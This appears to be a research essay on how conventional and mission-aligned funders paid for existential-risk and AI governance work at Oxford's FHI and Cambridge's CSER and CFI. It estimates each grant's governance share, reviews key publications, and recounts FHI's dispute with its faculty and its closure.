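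Despite these advantages, CSER's founders worked hard to win academic grants. They needed the larger sums, and they also appear to have thought that outside academic money would make the centre look more reputable. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that CSER had to be a "powerful" organisation academically and politically to influence policy. Two years later, he listed its early aims, which included making concern about existential risk more reputable. A grant from a body with no stake in the subject could help with that more than a gift from Tallinn, a co-founder.

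The role of seed money gives some support to the claim that the field missed conventional funding because it made too few applications. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh said CSER was missing opportunities because its staff had too little time. He estimated that £25,000 to £35,000 would pay for an assistant project manager for a year and expected this to have an "outsized impact". He was asking for money at the time, and some of the opportunities were probably events and partnerships, not grants. Still, a centre that could not afford one assistant was unlikely to have applied to every funder that might have supported it.

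### The missing refusals

The main weakness in all this evidence is that centres announce the grants they win but rarely mention failed applications. Six conventional grants between 2014 and 2019 came, or probably came, from formal applications: the Leverhulme grants for population ethics and CFI, the two Templeton grants, Bostrom's European grant and the Isaac Newton Trust's award. Only two refusals from the same period are well known, the European one and another from the Arts and Humanities Research Council.

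Six successes and two refusals would be a success rate of 75%, which is hardly believable for competitive research funding. If the centres had also made 20 unsuccessful applications that nobody announced, the true rate would be about 21%. Funders would then seem less eager to support this research than the 75% rate implies, and the centres would seem to have needed persistence and some luck.

The known refusals are probably not typical either. CSER told its supporters about them partly because reviewers had ranked both bids highly, and it would have had less reason to announce a bid that failed in the first round. In April 2014, FHI had also reached the final round for a small joint grant from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, but the result is not widely known.

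Some of the missing information is in private files. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, but Ó hÉigeartaigh said the funders had asked it not to keep these online. Reviewers' comments on the failed bids would be even more useful, because they might show whether the subject, the applicants or the cost was the problem. Without them, explanations of why a bid succeeded are hard to test, because it is hard to know how many bids with the same strengths failed.

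### Conventional funding since 2023

Conventional funders may have held back mainly because the subject embarrassed them or because there were too few good proposals. The period since 2023 partly tests both explanations. Governments now discuss risks from advanced AI openly, and far more academics work on them than in 2013, so funders should have become more generous if either explanation were right. An increase in funding therefore could not show which one was right, but the lack of an increase would count against both.

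The biggest change is that governments now fund this research. Britain set up a public body for AI safety in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund to help keep advanced AI systems under human control. This is long-term AI research, and much of the money is public. But the institute exists to reduce risks from AI, so by the test of purpose it is a mission-aligned funder, even though it belongs to a government. Its grants are therefore weak evidence of what a funder without that purpose would choose.

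Research councils have supported such work alongside mission-aligned funders. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees Britain's research councils, joined the coalition behind the Alignment Project. In the United States, the National Science Foundation partnered with Open Philanthropy to start a programme in 2023 on the safety of systems that use machine learning. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at CSER, where private donors who cared about the subject made it easier for a conventional funder to contribute. These partnerships do not show that the councils would have chosen the subject alone.

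General foundations have also moved into AI, but mostly to address its present effects. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment whose main areas include democracy, education, work and culture. Some of this will pay for AI governance research, but very little of it needs to be about systems that match or exceed human abilities.

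Neither the Leverhulme Trust, with its Durham centre, nor the Templeton charities have clearly returned to funding long-term AI research. They may have made smaller, less noticed awards, particularly to individual academics whose project titles do not mention long-term risk.

Respectability has so far brought a lot of new money to AI research, but the clearest support for long-term work still comes from funders that want to reduce the risk. This fits Sandberg's view better than the claim that conventional funders were simply waiting for proposals. This evidence is not decisive, because researchers who can get money from a specialised safety fund have less reason to spend months applying to a general one.

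## How much AI governance research the grants paid for

Between 2015 and 2019 the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded about £13 million for CFI and CSER. Only part of that paid for AI governance research. CSER also studied volcanoes and pandemics, and CFI studied animal minds and science fiction as well as policy. Both centres had to pay for directors, administrators and events, and CFI shared its grant with three other universities.

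The headline sums leave out the salaries that some of the researchers drew from elsewhere. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* names seven people behind CFI's work on governance and ethics. Three of them, Huw Price, Marta Halina and Anna Alexandrova, held ordinary academic posts in philosophy or the history of science. Cambridge presumably paid most of their salaries, so CFI got some of their time cheaply.

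### Two ways of counting

The amount of AI governance research the grants paid for depends heavily on which AI systems the definition covers. A narrow count includes only research on governing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, such as a study of who should control a superhuman system. A broad count also includes research on the policy and regulation of any other AI, such as a study of the law on police use of facial recognition.

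Two of CFI's leaders, executive director Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued in a 2019 commentary that researchers should not separate short-term risks from long-term ones so sharply, because research plans and policies should consider them together. Their argument is reasonable, since a law that makes companies report accidents with today's AI could also give a government the staff and habits it would need to supervise much more powerful systems.

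The division is still useful for working out what a grant paid for, since mission-aligned donors cared mostly about the narrow kind of research. But some projects fit it awkwardly. The University of Cambridge describes a project at CFI and CSER, led by Jess Whittlestone, on "intermediate" advances in AI, which fall short of human-level AI but might still have extreme and long-lasting effects on society. The narrow count leaves this project out, although many people who worry about advanced AI would want to fund it.

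### CFI's first projects

At least two of the early projects at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) were about governance. One of them, Policy and Responsible Innovation, dealt with how technologists, policymakers and others would need to work together to develop AI responsibly, according to CFI's *Completed Projects*. CFI thought there were good prospects for a culture of "safety and benefits" in the industry, and cited as evidence the open letter from the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference, which many leading researchers in companies and universities had signed.

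The other project was on the regulation of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to *Autonomous Weapons*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) took up the subject because the military value of such weapons is a strong incentive to develop high-level AI. In 2017 a group of government experts discussed them at the United Nations for the first time, under a treaty on conventional weapons. CFI wanted to put people who worried about military AI in touch with experts on international law and the history of arms control.

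Both projects belong in the broad count. The policy project could also belong in the narrow count, since the Puerto Rico conference had been partly about superhuman AI. The weapons project fits the narrow count less well, because a drone can select its own targets without matching human abilities in general. CFI's other early research was not mainly about governance.

If CFI opened with six projects, including these two, and each received an equal share of the grant for the whole ten years, the two governance projects would have received a third of £10 million, or about £3.3 million. The equal split is an assumption, and neither the Trust nor Cambridge appears to have published a budget for each project. Price later counted ten projects at the centre. If two of those ten were about governance, their share would fall to £2 million.

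Staff numbers provide a rough check on this range. CFI expected to create about ten postdoctoral posts with £1 million a year, or about £100,000 a year per post, including a share of the centre's running costs. At that rate, £2 million to £3.3 million would have paid for two or three researchers to work on governance for ten years.

That is plausible. The University of Cambridge names two postdoctoral researchers in its account of CFI's governance work, Rune Nyrup and Karina Vold, and Whittlestone was first author of two of the publications it lists. But Nyrup started only in April 2017, and Vold stayed for less than three years. CFI now lists both governance projects as completed. If they ended long before 2026 and no similar projects replaced them, £3.3 million is too high.

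### The first Templeton grant

The same method is misleading for CSER because it estimates spending on all AI research, most of which was probably not about governance. *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge* (2021), by Templeton World Charity Foundation staff, sorts the main threats into biological, environmental and AI risks. Splitting the first grant of $2.7 million equally among the three would put about $915,000 into AI.

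The five postdoctoral posts are a better guide to how much of the grant went to AI governance. Only the post on responsible innovation was clearly close to governance, and AI was one of its three example technologies. If the five posts cost the same and the researcher divided the time equally among the three technologies, AI governance received one fifteenth of the grant, or about $183,000. If the grant was instead split equally among the four advertised subprojects, the share was one twelfth, or about $229,000.

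By the same reasoning, Yang Liu's work on decision theory and AI received up to a fifth of the grant, or about $549,000. The Templeton money may therefore have paid for two or three times as much mathematical and philosophical work on AI as work on AI governance.

Another funder paid for the AI policy researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and by early 2020 CSER listed AI and the management of extreme technological risks as separate research areas. Both facts suggest that much of its AI work took place outside the Templeton project.

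The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists 29 papers, videos and other items from that project, 20 of which are peer-reviewed papers. Several are about governance, for example of chemical weapons, the interests of future generations and slow-moving catastrophes, but none has AI governance as its stated subject. Only one title mentions machine learning, and that item is about CSER's bibliography.

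### Searching the acknowledgements

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, often with a grant number. In principle, one could search for papers that mention a grant's number and count those about governance, rather than guess from budgets how much governance research the grant paid for.

Searches for TWCF0128, the number of the first Templeton grant, and RC-2015-067, believed to be the number of the Leverhulme grant, led to one paper connected with each grant. Neither paper is about AI governance.

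The Templeton paper, Price's *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), draws lessons from cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. Price wrote that the grant had made "some of this work" possible. He had been discussing the material with colleagues for about ten years, and the paper appeared more than three years after the grant officially ended. The paper fits the project's focus on the culture of science but does not address AI policy.

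The Leverhulme paper is *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), a work of cognitive science. One of its authors thanks the Leverhulme Trust "via CFI" but gives no grant number, so searching only for the grant number would miss the paper. The authors thank more than a dozen funders in all, including the European Union, a US Navy research office and Open Philanthropy. The acknowledgements don't show how much each one paid. Counting the whole paper as Leverhulme-funded would greatly overstate the Trust's contribution, and any equal share, perhaps a fourteenth, would be arbitrary.

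The method has other faults. Short commentaries often have no acknowledgements, and most advice to governments has none. Ordinary searches miss many paywalled papers, so someone with access to a good bibliographic database would find more. A researcher paid entirely from a centre's core grant may name the centre as an employer but not think to thank its funder.

Not finding governance papers is therefore weak evidence that the grants paid for none. The University of Cambridge links one governance publication directly to the Leverhulme grant. The authors' employers and the timing of their work give further clues about whether the grants paid for some of the others.

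### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is probably the best-known work on AI governance from any of the three centres. It came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Eleven of the 26 authors worked at FHI or CSER, and one of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, also belonged to CFI. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and companies, including three from OpenAI.

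*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do deliberate harm. One of its main examples was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a particular victim and writes a message designed to win that person's trust. This works better than sending the same crude email to everyone, but it takes much more labour, which limits how many people an attacker can target. If AI could do the research and the writing, an attacker could send tailored messages to many more people.

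"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes three ways its authors expected AI to change security threats. AI would make existing attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets. It would make new attacks possible, such as one with a swarm of thousands of tiny drones that no human team could steer. It would also make attacks more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace. The report applies this analysis to computer security, physical security and politics, where the concerns were mass surveillance, tailored propaganda and fake videos.

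They thought defenders could sometimes win, because large technology companies have good reasons to protect their users, as they already do with spam filters, and defenders can use AI too. Defence was likely to succeed where the solution was easy to see and suited the interests of those who had to adopt it. They were less hopeful about manipulation, because people are harder to secure than computers. They also worried that individuals, small firms and poor states might not be able to afford good defences.

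Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take seriously that others might misuse their work. They should also learn from fields that have faced this problem for longer, such as computer security. Finally, the discussion should include a wider range of experts and affected groups. The many subjects they suggested for further study included assessing the risks of some results before publishing them.

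This paper clearly belongs in the broad count of AI governance research, but not in the narrow one. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It explicitly excludes human-level AI, apart from a short discussion in the conclusion, and it also leaves out races between developers who might neglect safety to get ahead.

The report's acknowledgements name only one funder, the Future of Life Institute, which supported the work "in part". On the acknowledgements alone, CSER's best-known governance publication would count as mission-aligned, but they probably leave out some of its funding. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, co-authors Shahar Avin and Simon Beard joined CSER in September 2015 and April 2016. The Templeton grant was then the core of CSER's funding, so it may well have paid for some of the time they spent on the report.

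The University of Cambridge claims that the work changed how OpenAI publishes its research. In early 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of some results, which the university presents as following CSER's recommendation. The claim comes from an impact case study, which universities write for the national assessment of their research and so make as favourable as possible. Three of the joint report's authors were from OpenAI, which makes the claim even harder to judge. OpenAI may have followed CSER's advice, or its staff may have added an idea they already favoured to the report.

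### Races, international law and principles

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) discusses one of the dangers that the malicious use report had left out. Politicians and companies had begun to describe AI as a race, and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. The paper distinguishes the danger of a real race from the danger of talking about one. In a real race, developers may neglect safety for fear of coming second, and the tension may make conflict between states more likely. Talk of a race can have similar effects even if nobody is racing yet, because each side may speed up when it hears that the other is doing so.

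Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered what AI researchers could do about this and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Their paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. It fits the narrow count better than the malicious use report does, since a race for strategic advantage matters most if the prize is extremely powerful AI. But much of the argument would also apply to a race for better military drones.

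No funder is listed in the abstract, but Leverhulme money very likely supported the paper, because the Trust provided most of CFI's funding and Cave had worked at CFI since July 2016. The funding for Ó hÉigeartaigh's work on the paper is harder to trace, since both CFI and CSER employed him.

The work most clearly linked to Leverhulme is a much less famous chapter on AI and robots, which Martina Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for an Oxford handbook on the international law of global security. They studied the harm these machines might do across the world and how international law and regulation could respond. The University of Cambridge says the chapter came from research "conducted as part of the Leverhulme Grant". It doesn't say this about the other publications in its case study, but that is probably because the chapter was the only one it did not list as peer-reviewed, so it had to establish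 the chapter's quality in another way.

In 2019, Whittlestone, Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave argued that the field of AI ethics should develop ways to deal with conflicts between principles instead of writing more lists of them. Companies and governments had published many such lists, with items such as fairness, privacy and public benefit. Hardly anyone objects to these principles in general, but they can conflict. For example, a hospital might diagnose patients more accurately if it gave an AI system everyone's medical records, but it would then have to decide how much privacy to give up. A list that recommends both accuracy and privacy doesn't help with that decision.

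This is governance research only on the broad count. The same four authors and Kanta Dihal also wrote a longer report on what researchers still needed to find out about the ethics of algorithms, data and AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that supports social research, commissioned it to help define the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a new research body on data and AI. Nuffield is a conventional funder by the test of purpose, so the report was conventionally funded, but a count based on authors' employers would wrongly credit all of it to Leverhulme.

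CFI also received money from the Wellcome Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, separate from the two Templeton grants to CSER. The two centres' joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, studied the long-lasting effects of AI and how policy could influence them. Once the same people were working for both centres on several grants at the same time, no one could have said exactly which funder had paid for a particular idea.

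### Advice to governments

Some of the governance work took the form of policy advice rather than papers. CFI's researchers gave evidence to both houses of the British Parliament, and in 2016 a House of Commons committee agreed with Price's suggestion that the country needed a body to oversee AI. The government later set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it. Cora Govett, a senior official in the responsible department, wrote that Cave had "heavily shaped" the new body's early programme. The University of Cambridge, which collected her statement for its case study, acknowledges that many other organisations had also asked for such a body.

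CSER did similar work. Its researchers sent the European Commission two written submissions on the Commission's AI plans and, according to the University of Cambridge, contributed to the UN negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2018. The grants partly paid for the time this advice took, but a count of publications would not include it. Nearly all of the advice was about systems that existed or were close to existing, so it adds to the broad count but barely to the narrow one.

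### The estimate

The publications give a rough way to divide CFI's governance spending between the two counts. Cambridge cites seven works in its case study on CFI, and five are about governance in the broad sense. The other two are a paper on how race features in the way people imagine AI, and a competition in which AI systems attempt tests designed for animals. Two of the five governance works, one on races to develop AI and one on the gap between short-term and long-term concerns, deal at least partly with very advanced AI. If the money followed the same pattern, two fifths of CFI's governance spending went to governance in the narrow sense.

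Five works are a tiny sample, and Cambridge chose them because they had already influenced policy by 2020, which favours research on existing systems. On the other hand, counting the two works as entirely narrow is generous.

The estimate for the second Templeton grant, $1.6 million from 2019, is even cruder. One of the grant's three strands was about policy, and the malicious use of AI was one of the three risks in its description. Assuming equal splits, that makes a ninth of the grant, about $178,000, or £140,000 at $1.30 to the pound. None of that money had to go to work on human-level AI.

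| Grant | Total | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme grant for CFI | £10 million | £2.0 million to £3.3 million | £0.8 million to £1.3 million |
| First Templeton grant | £1.8 million | £0.12 million to £0.15 million | at most £0.15 million |
| Second Templeton grant | £1.2 million | £0.14 million | close to zero |
| All three | £13 million | £2.3 million to £3.6 million | £0.8 million to £1.5 million |

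On these assumptions, between a sixth and just over a quarter of the money went to AI governance of any kind, and roughly a tenth or less to the governance of AI at or beyond human level. The ranges reflect changes to only some of the assumptions, so the true figures could easily lie outside them. Almost all the uncertainty is about CFI, and doubling or halving the Templeton estimates barely changes the totals.

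The table leaves out FHI's European grant, which had AI as one of its three case studies and produced some work on global governance. Including it would raise both counts a little.

### Spending across the field

The most useful contemporary estimate of spending on the whole field is Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017). He counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If only part of an organisation's work was relevant, he estimated that part from its list of projects. He also tried to record money when researchers spent it, not when a funder announced it. This makes a large difference for CFI, which, a year after the award, had hardly begun to spend its £10 million.

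He estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Much of this went to technical research. His closest category to AI governance was "AI strategy", for which his individual estimates add up to about $1.5 million in 2016, less than a quarter of the total, and about $2.1 million for 2017.

AI Impacts also reports that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, although Farquhar's individual figures imply growth closer to 60%. He called the 2017 numbers "a very loose guess", and some of the other figures came from private conversations. The data are good enough to show the scale of the field, but too rough for comparing similar amounts.

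Farquhar excluded people who worked on near-term AI policy, so his strategy figures should be compared with the narrow count. CFI's narrow governance research cost an average of £80,000 to £130,000 a year over ten years, or very roughly $100,000 to $170,000 at 2017 exchange rates. That is 5% to 8% of the $2.1 million he expected the field to spend on strategy in 2017. His figure for CFI that year was higher, at $500,000, but he classed it as ethics research and included work on aligning AI with human values.

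The Future of Life Institute gave the joint policy centre of FHI and CSER £1 million specifically for work on AI that exceeds human abilities. If the centre spent the money as promised, this mission-aligned grant bought about as much narrow governance research as the Leverhulme grant, which was ten times as large. On the broad count, the Leverhulme grant probably bought two or three times as much governance research as the smaller one, along with a lot of philosophy and cognitive science.

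Conventional funders may have contributed more through FHI than through CFI. Farquhar thought that FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did almost all the field's work in 2014 and spent roughly equal amounts, which would mean FHI spent something over $800,000. Conventional funders supplied more than 80% of FHI's budget of about $1.2 million, so its other donors gave at most about $240,000 a year. If Farquhar was right, conventional money must have paid for more than $500,000 of FHI's work on AI and related strategy that year, more than CFI spent on governance each year even on the broad count.

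That figure is probably too high. About $500,000 of the year's budget came from Amlin for the insurance project, which would leave only about $700,000 for everything else the institute did. Farquhar probably counted some of FHI's general research as work on AI, and not all of the strategy work was about governance. But the Oxford Martin School's broad terms let FHI study advanced AI without applying for an AI grant.

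## Whether conventional money led to different research

A grant can affect far more research than it pays for, because academics often choose their questions with the next application in mind. People who worked at the three centres disagree about whether this influence did any good. Some say academic money took researchers away from the questions they thought most important. Others say universities and their funders bring in questions, audiences and critics that mission-aligned donors would miss.

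### Two views of academic money

Sandberg holds the first view. In a footnote he reprints an online comment, apparently by a colleague at FHI, about why the institute's early work was so scattered. The commenter writes that private donors gave too little, so the staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do some work that was less relevant than what they would have chosen. That work might then discourage private donors, leaving FHI even more dependent on academic funders.

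Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the "currency" of the philosophy faculty was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. Reviewers for academic funders mostly come from faculties, so a researcher who needs their approval has a reason to pick questions that will make good papers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration before moving to Cambridge and posts on the EA Forum as Sean_o_h, is more worried about losing academic research. He argues that AI companies have attracted many of the most ethically motivated researchers, and that funders lost interest in universities because the exciting work seemed to be inside the companies. That left fewer independent people to criticise the companies and advise governments. He gives the example of a report he co-wrote with OpenAI's policy staff, and now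 thinks his name on it probably made the company look more trustworthy than it was.

This argument supports independent researchers rather than any particular funder, since a mission-aligned donor could pay for them too. FHI made a more direct case for conventional money when it took on the insurance project for Amlin. It argued that the money was not available to other existential risk groups, so FHI was not taking it from them, and that the project would introduce its ideas to people who had never come across them.

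Both views could be right. A grant for insurance research may distract one philosopher from existential risk while getting 30 people in the insurance industry to think about systemic collapse.

### FHI before and after its large grants

FHI is the closest thing to a comparison, because the same director led it under both kinds of funding. In its first decade, its money came mainly from the Martin School, the Amlin contract and smaller grants. Sandberg says that staff sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills", and that they may have produced a fair amount of the early work mainly to fulfil grants.

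Open Philanthropy's awards in 2017 and 2018 removed much of this pressure. Researchers could set up their own groups within FHI and run them with wide autonomy. The institute expanded its work on biological risks, started a two-year programme for young researchers who had not settled on a subject, and paid for doctoral students in fields from law to zoology. Later it began a programme on digital minds, which examined what the possible sentience of AI would mean for ethics and policy. Ough reports that the pressure to publish in traditional ways also eased over time.

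Some of FHI's most original work dates from the years when it had little money, which weakens this apparent evidence that academic funding had held it back. In 2007 it held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a mind into a computer, and published a technical roadmap the next year. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, which Sandberg considers a milestone in building an academic community around the subject.

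In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg published a paper on how to judge claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. If the true risk in that case were one in a thousand, the overall risk would be about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the calculation suggests. The paper was both respectable philosophy of science and research on existential risk, so FHI did not always have to choose between the two.

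FHI turned to AI before it had large-scale mission-aligned funding. It held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Private gifts may have paid for some of this, but the Martin School was FHI's main funder at the time.

It is doubtful that funders imposed even the early work on human enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online group that hoped to radically improve human bodies and minds, so European money for enhancement research suited them. FHI wound this work down from about 2010, when its members decided that catastrophic risks and AI mattered more. Some of what now seems like a distraction was probably a genuine interest that they later outgrew.

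FHI's aims and size also changed. In 2008 it promised on its website to bring "excellent scholarship" to big-picture questions, wording that Sandberg calls blander than the original. By 2016 it promised to work where it could "make the greatest positive difference". This new wording appeared before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, so the grant can't have caused it. FHI also grew about tenfold, and a larger institute can cover more subjects whoever funds it.

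This evidence comes largely from FHI's own account. Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete, and nobody has published an independent comparison of the research from the two periods. The evidence supports the conclusion that early FHI researchers spent some time on projects they would not have chosen, but it doesn't show how much better the research became once they could choose.

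Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on the subject is worth more than large sums, so his advice is more about the terms of a grant than who gives it. A conventional funder can offer such terms, as the Martin School partly did, and a mission-aligned donor can insist on a narrow project with quarterly targets.

### What CFI studied and who paid

CFI is a useful second case because Leverhulme, a conventional funder, gave it the kind of long, flexible grant that Sandberg recommends. Its leaders used the money to start a range of projects, then found other funders for several of them.

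| Theme | Main questions | Known funders and partners besides Leverhulme |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of intelligence | How do the abilities of machines, animals and people differ, and how can researchers test them? | DARPA, for a project on measuring AI |
| Narratives | How do stories about intelligent machines affect research and regulation? | The Royal Society as a partner; the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind |
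| Justice | How does AI make inequalities of race, gender and class worse, and how could it reduce them? | Stiftung Mercator |
| Ethics and policy | What should people do when principles such as privacy and accuracy conflict? | The Nuffield Foundation, for one report |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility | Which developments in AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects? | Unclear |

The narratives work began in 2017 as a joint project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The researchers found that English-language stories tended to focus on humanlike robots, showed a narrow range of people, and expressed extreme hope or extreme fear. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives*, the foundation then gave $229,960 for a wider study from December 2018 to July 2021. Kanta Dihal directed it and planned ten workshops around the world to collect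 ideas about AI from regions usually left out of the debate.

*AI: Narratives and Justice*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, names DeepMind as the other funder of this study. DeepMind doesn't fit easily into either category of funder. It builds the technology the stories are about, so it has a commercial interest in what people think of AI. However, a study of stories in ten regions seems an unlikely way to promote its products.

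The largest known award for a later theme was a 2022 grant from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, for work on AI and "core human values". The University of Bonn (2022) announced that the award was worth €3.8 million and went to a partnership led by Stephen Cave at CFI and the philosopher Markus Gabriel at Bonn, with about half going to CFI. According to the University of Cambridge, CFI would use the money to produce design principles, toolkits and training to help AI developers avoid building existing inequalities into their products. The University of Bonn's *What does artificial intelligence do to us* gives the term as five years, so CFI's share was worth about £320,000 a year, roughly a third of what Leverhulme paid all four universities together a year.

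AI: Futures and Responsibility, Ó hÉigeartaigh's joint programme with CSER, is the part of CFI closest to the worries that led to the original bid. The University of Cambridge's *AI: Futures and Responsibility* describes work ranging from finding neglected AI risks to advising the British government, the EU and the UN. Some of the group's recent research plainly concerns very capable systems. The programme's *Academic papers* lists a 2024 study of the obstacles to making large language models safe, and another on lessons about AI races from simulation games.

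The programme's funding is harder to trace. CSER thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other mission-aligned funders in the statement announcing the programme, so these funders may have paid for part of it. Leverhulme's core grant could have paid for CFI's side.

By about 2025 this sort of work was a minority of what CFI did. An estimate of the number of people working in AI governance had included all 25 of CFI's full-time-equivalent staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that "maybe a quarter", or about six people, worked on subjects relevant to governing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. He included his own programme and much of the Kinds of Intelligence group, which mainly tests AI systems but uses the results to advise policymakers.

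Leverhulme's grant probably also couldn't have paid for twenty-five people. At roughly £100,000 a year for each post, they would have cost £2.5 million a year, and the Trust gave CFI and its partners £1 million a year. Other funders or the university must have paid for many of them.

### Funders, directors or the field

CFI's leaders seem to have chosen most of the themes before the later funders arrived. The narratives project was more than a year old when the Templeton money started. CFI was preparing projects on gender and on "decolonising" AI while the Templeton study was still running, so Stiftung Mercator probably enlarged existing plans.

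Price said that each project had its own academic leader and that most projects employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Because the leaders included philosophers, historians and literary scholars, CFI was unlikely to study only superhuman machines. One of its early projects was about AI and democracy.

The Leverhulme Trust's funding call left the subject open, and there is no sign that the Trust later pushed CFI in any direction. The Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the new centres an investment in "discovery-led research" in a statement published by Trinity College, Cambridge.

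Events outside Cambridge also influenced the research. When CFI opened, most harms from AI were still hypothetical or little known to the public. Within a few years there were many documented cases of AI systems treating people unfairly because of race or sex. CFI cites a notorious one in which Google's image-tagging software labelled some Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by removing the label. Researchers studying AI and society could hardly ignore such cases, and journals, governments and foundations were asking about them too.

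Funders still had a less direct influence, probably more on which themes grew than on which ones started. CFI's share of the Mercator grant was about nine times the Templeton grant for narratives, and no conventional award of similar size for long-term AI research at CFI after 2015 is publicly known. If leaders apply for support on five themes and outside funders pay generously for two, those two will have more staff in a few years, even if nobody ordered it.

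The same process may explain the range of subjects CFI advertises to donors today. The University of Cambridge lists feminist AI, automated warfare, consciousness, democracy and the natural environment, among others. This supports the claim that conventional money widened the range of questions, since few mission-aligned donors would have paid for all of them. The opposite claim also has some support, because CFI began with concern about the long-term future of AI and three quarters of its staff now work mainly on something else. Whether that is a loss depends on how much one values the other research, which CFI's humanities scholars don't appear to regard as a distraction.

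### FHI's quarrel with its faculty

Conventional research money usually goes to universities, so a centre that wants it has to accept a university's rules. These rules became a heavy burden for FHI. Carrick Flynn, one of its administrators, counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and Oxford had approved it. Colleagues jokingly made that amount of work a unit called "the Oxford".

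The rules also limited who could do the research. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and hard to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career. Because the university made it very difficult to dismiss staff, FHI gave people two- or three-year contracts and renewed perhaps 30% of them. In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that short contracts put off mid-career academics who would have to give up a permanent job, particularly those with families.

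Relations with the faculty became much worse as FHI grew. The hiring freeze that began in 2020 stopped FHI from recruiting researchers even though it had Open Philanthropy money to pay them. During the pandemic, FHI researchers ran a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. A donor offered to pay for a larger version, but the work needed outside software engineers and Oxford's procedures made the gift too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

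In 2021 the AI governance team left to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration, but this is FHI's account, and some of the team may have had other reasons. The centre still had access to mission-aligned money after leaving the university. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $552,000 from Jaan Tallinn for its general support in the 2026 round.

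FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford, joining a college or moving to the physics department, but many valued the connection with the university and none of the plans worked out. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and he published an apology that also drew criticism. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. That winter the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

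### Who was to blame

Flynn wrote that FHI died "because Oxford killed it". In the same online discussion, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the biggest cause. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, FHI's staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator once a month and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible, sometimes through a procedure FHI had been ignoring. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife, who was stuck at an airport.

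This story is from FHI's early years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the institute may not have been able to win such goodwill later. But other insiders also found fault with FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics.

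The faculty's account is mostly missing. Its chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university gave him only a general statement about reviewing its research structures. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed FHI because it lacked the administrative capacity to manage it, and told him the old email played no part. Ough's history appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest donor, but the history reports the complaints about Bostrom at some length.

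Conventional funders did not directly cause the freeze, since Open Philanthropy was by then FHI's main funder. A university base alone can't explain the closure either, because CFI and CSER are still open at Cambridge. The Global Priorities Institute, also in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, outlasted FHI too. Ough describes that institute as similarly big-picture but less zany and easier for academics to recognise as one of their own.

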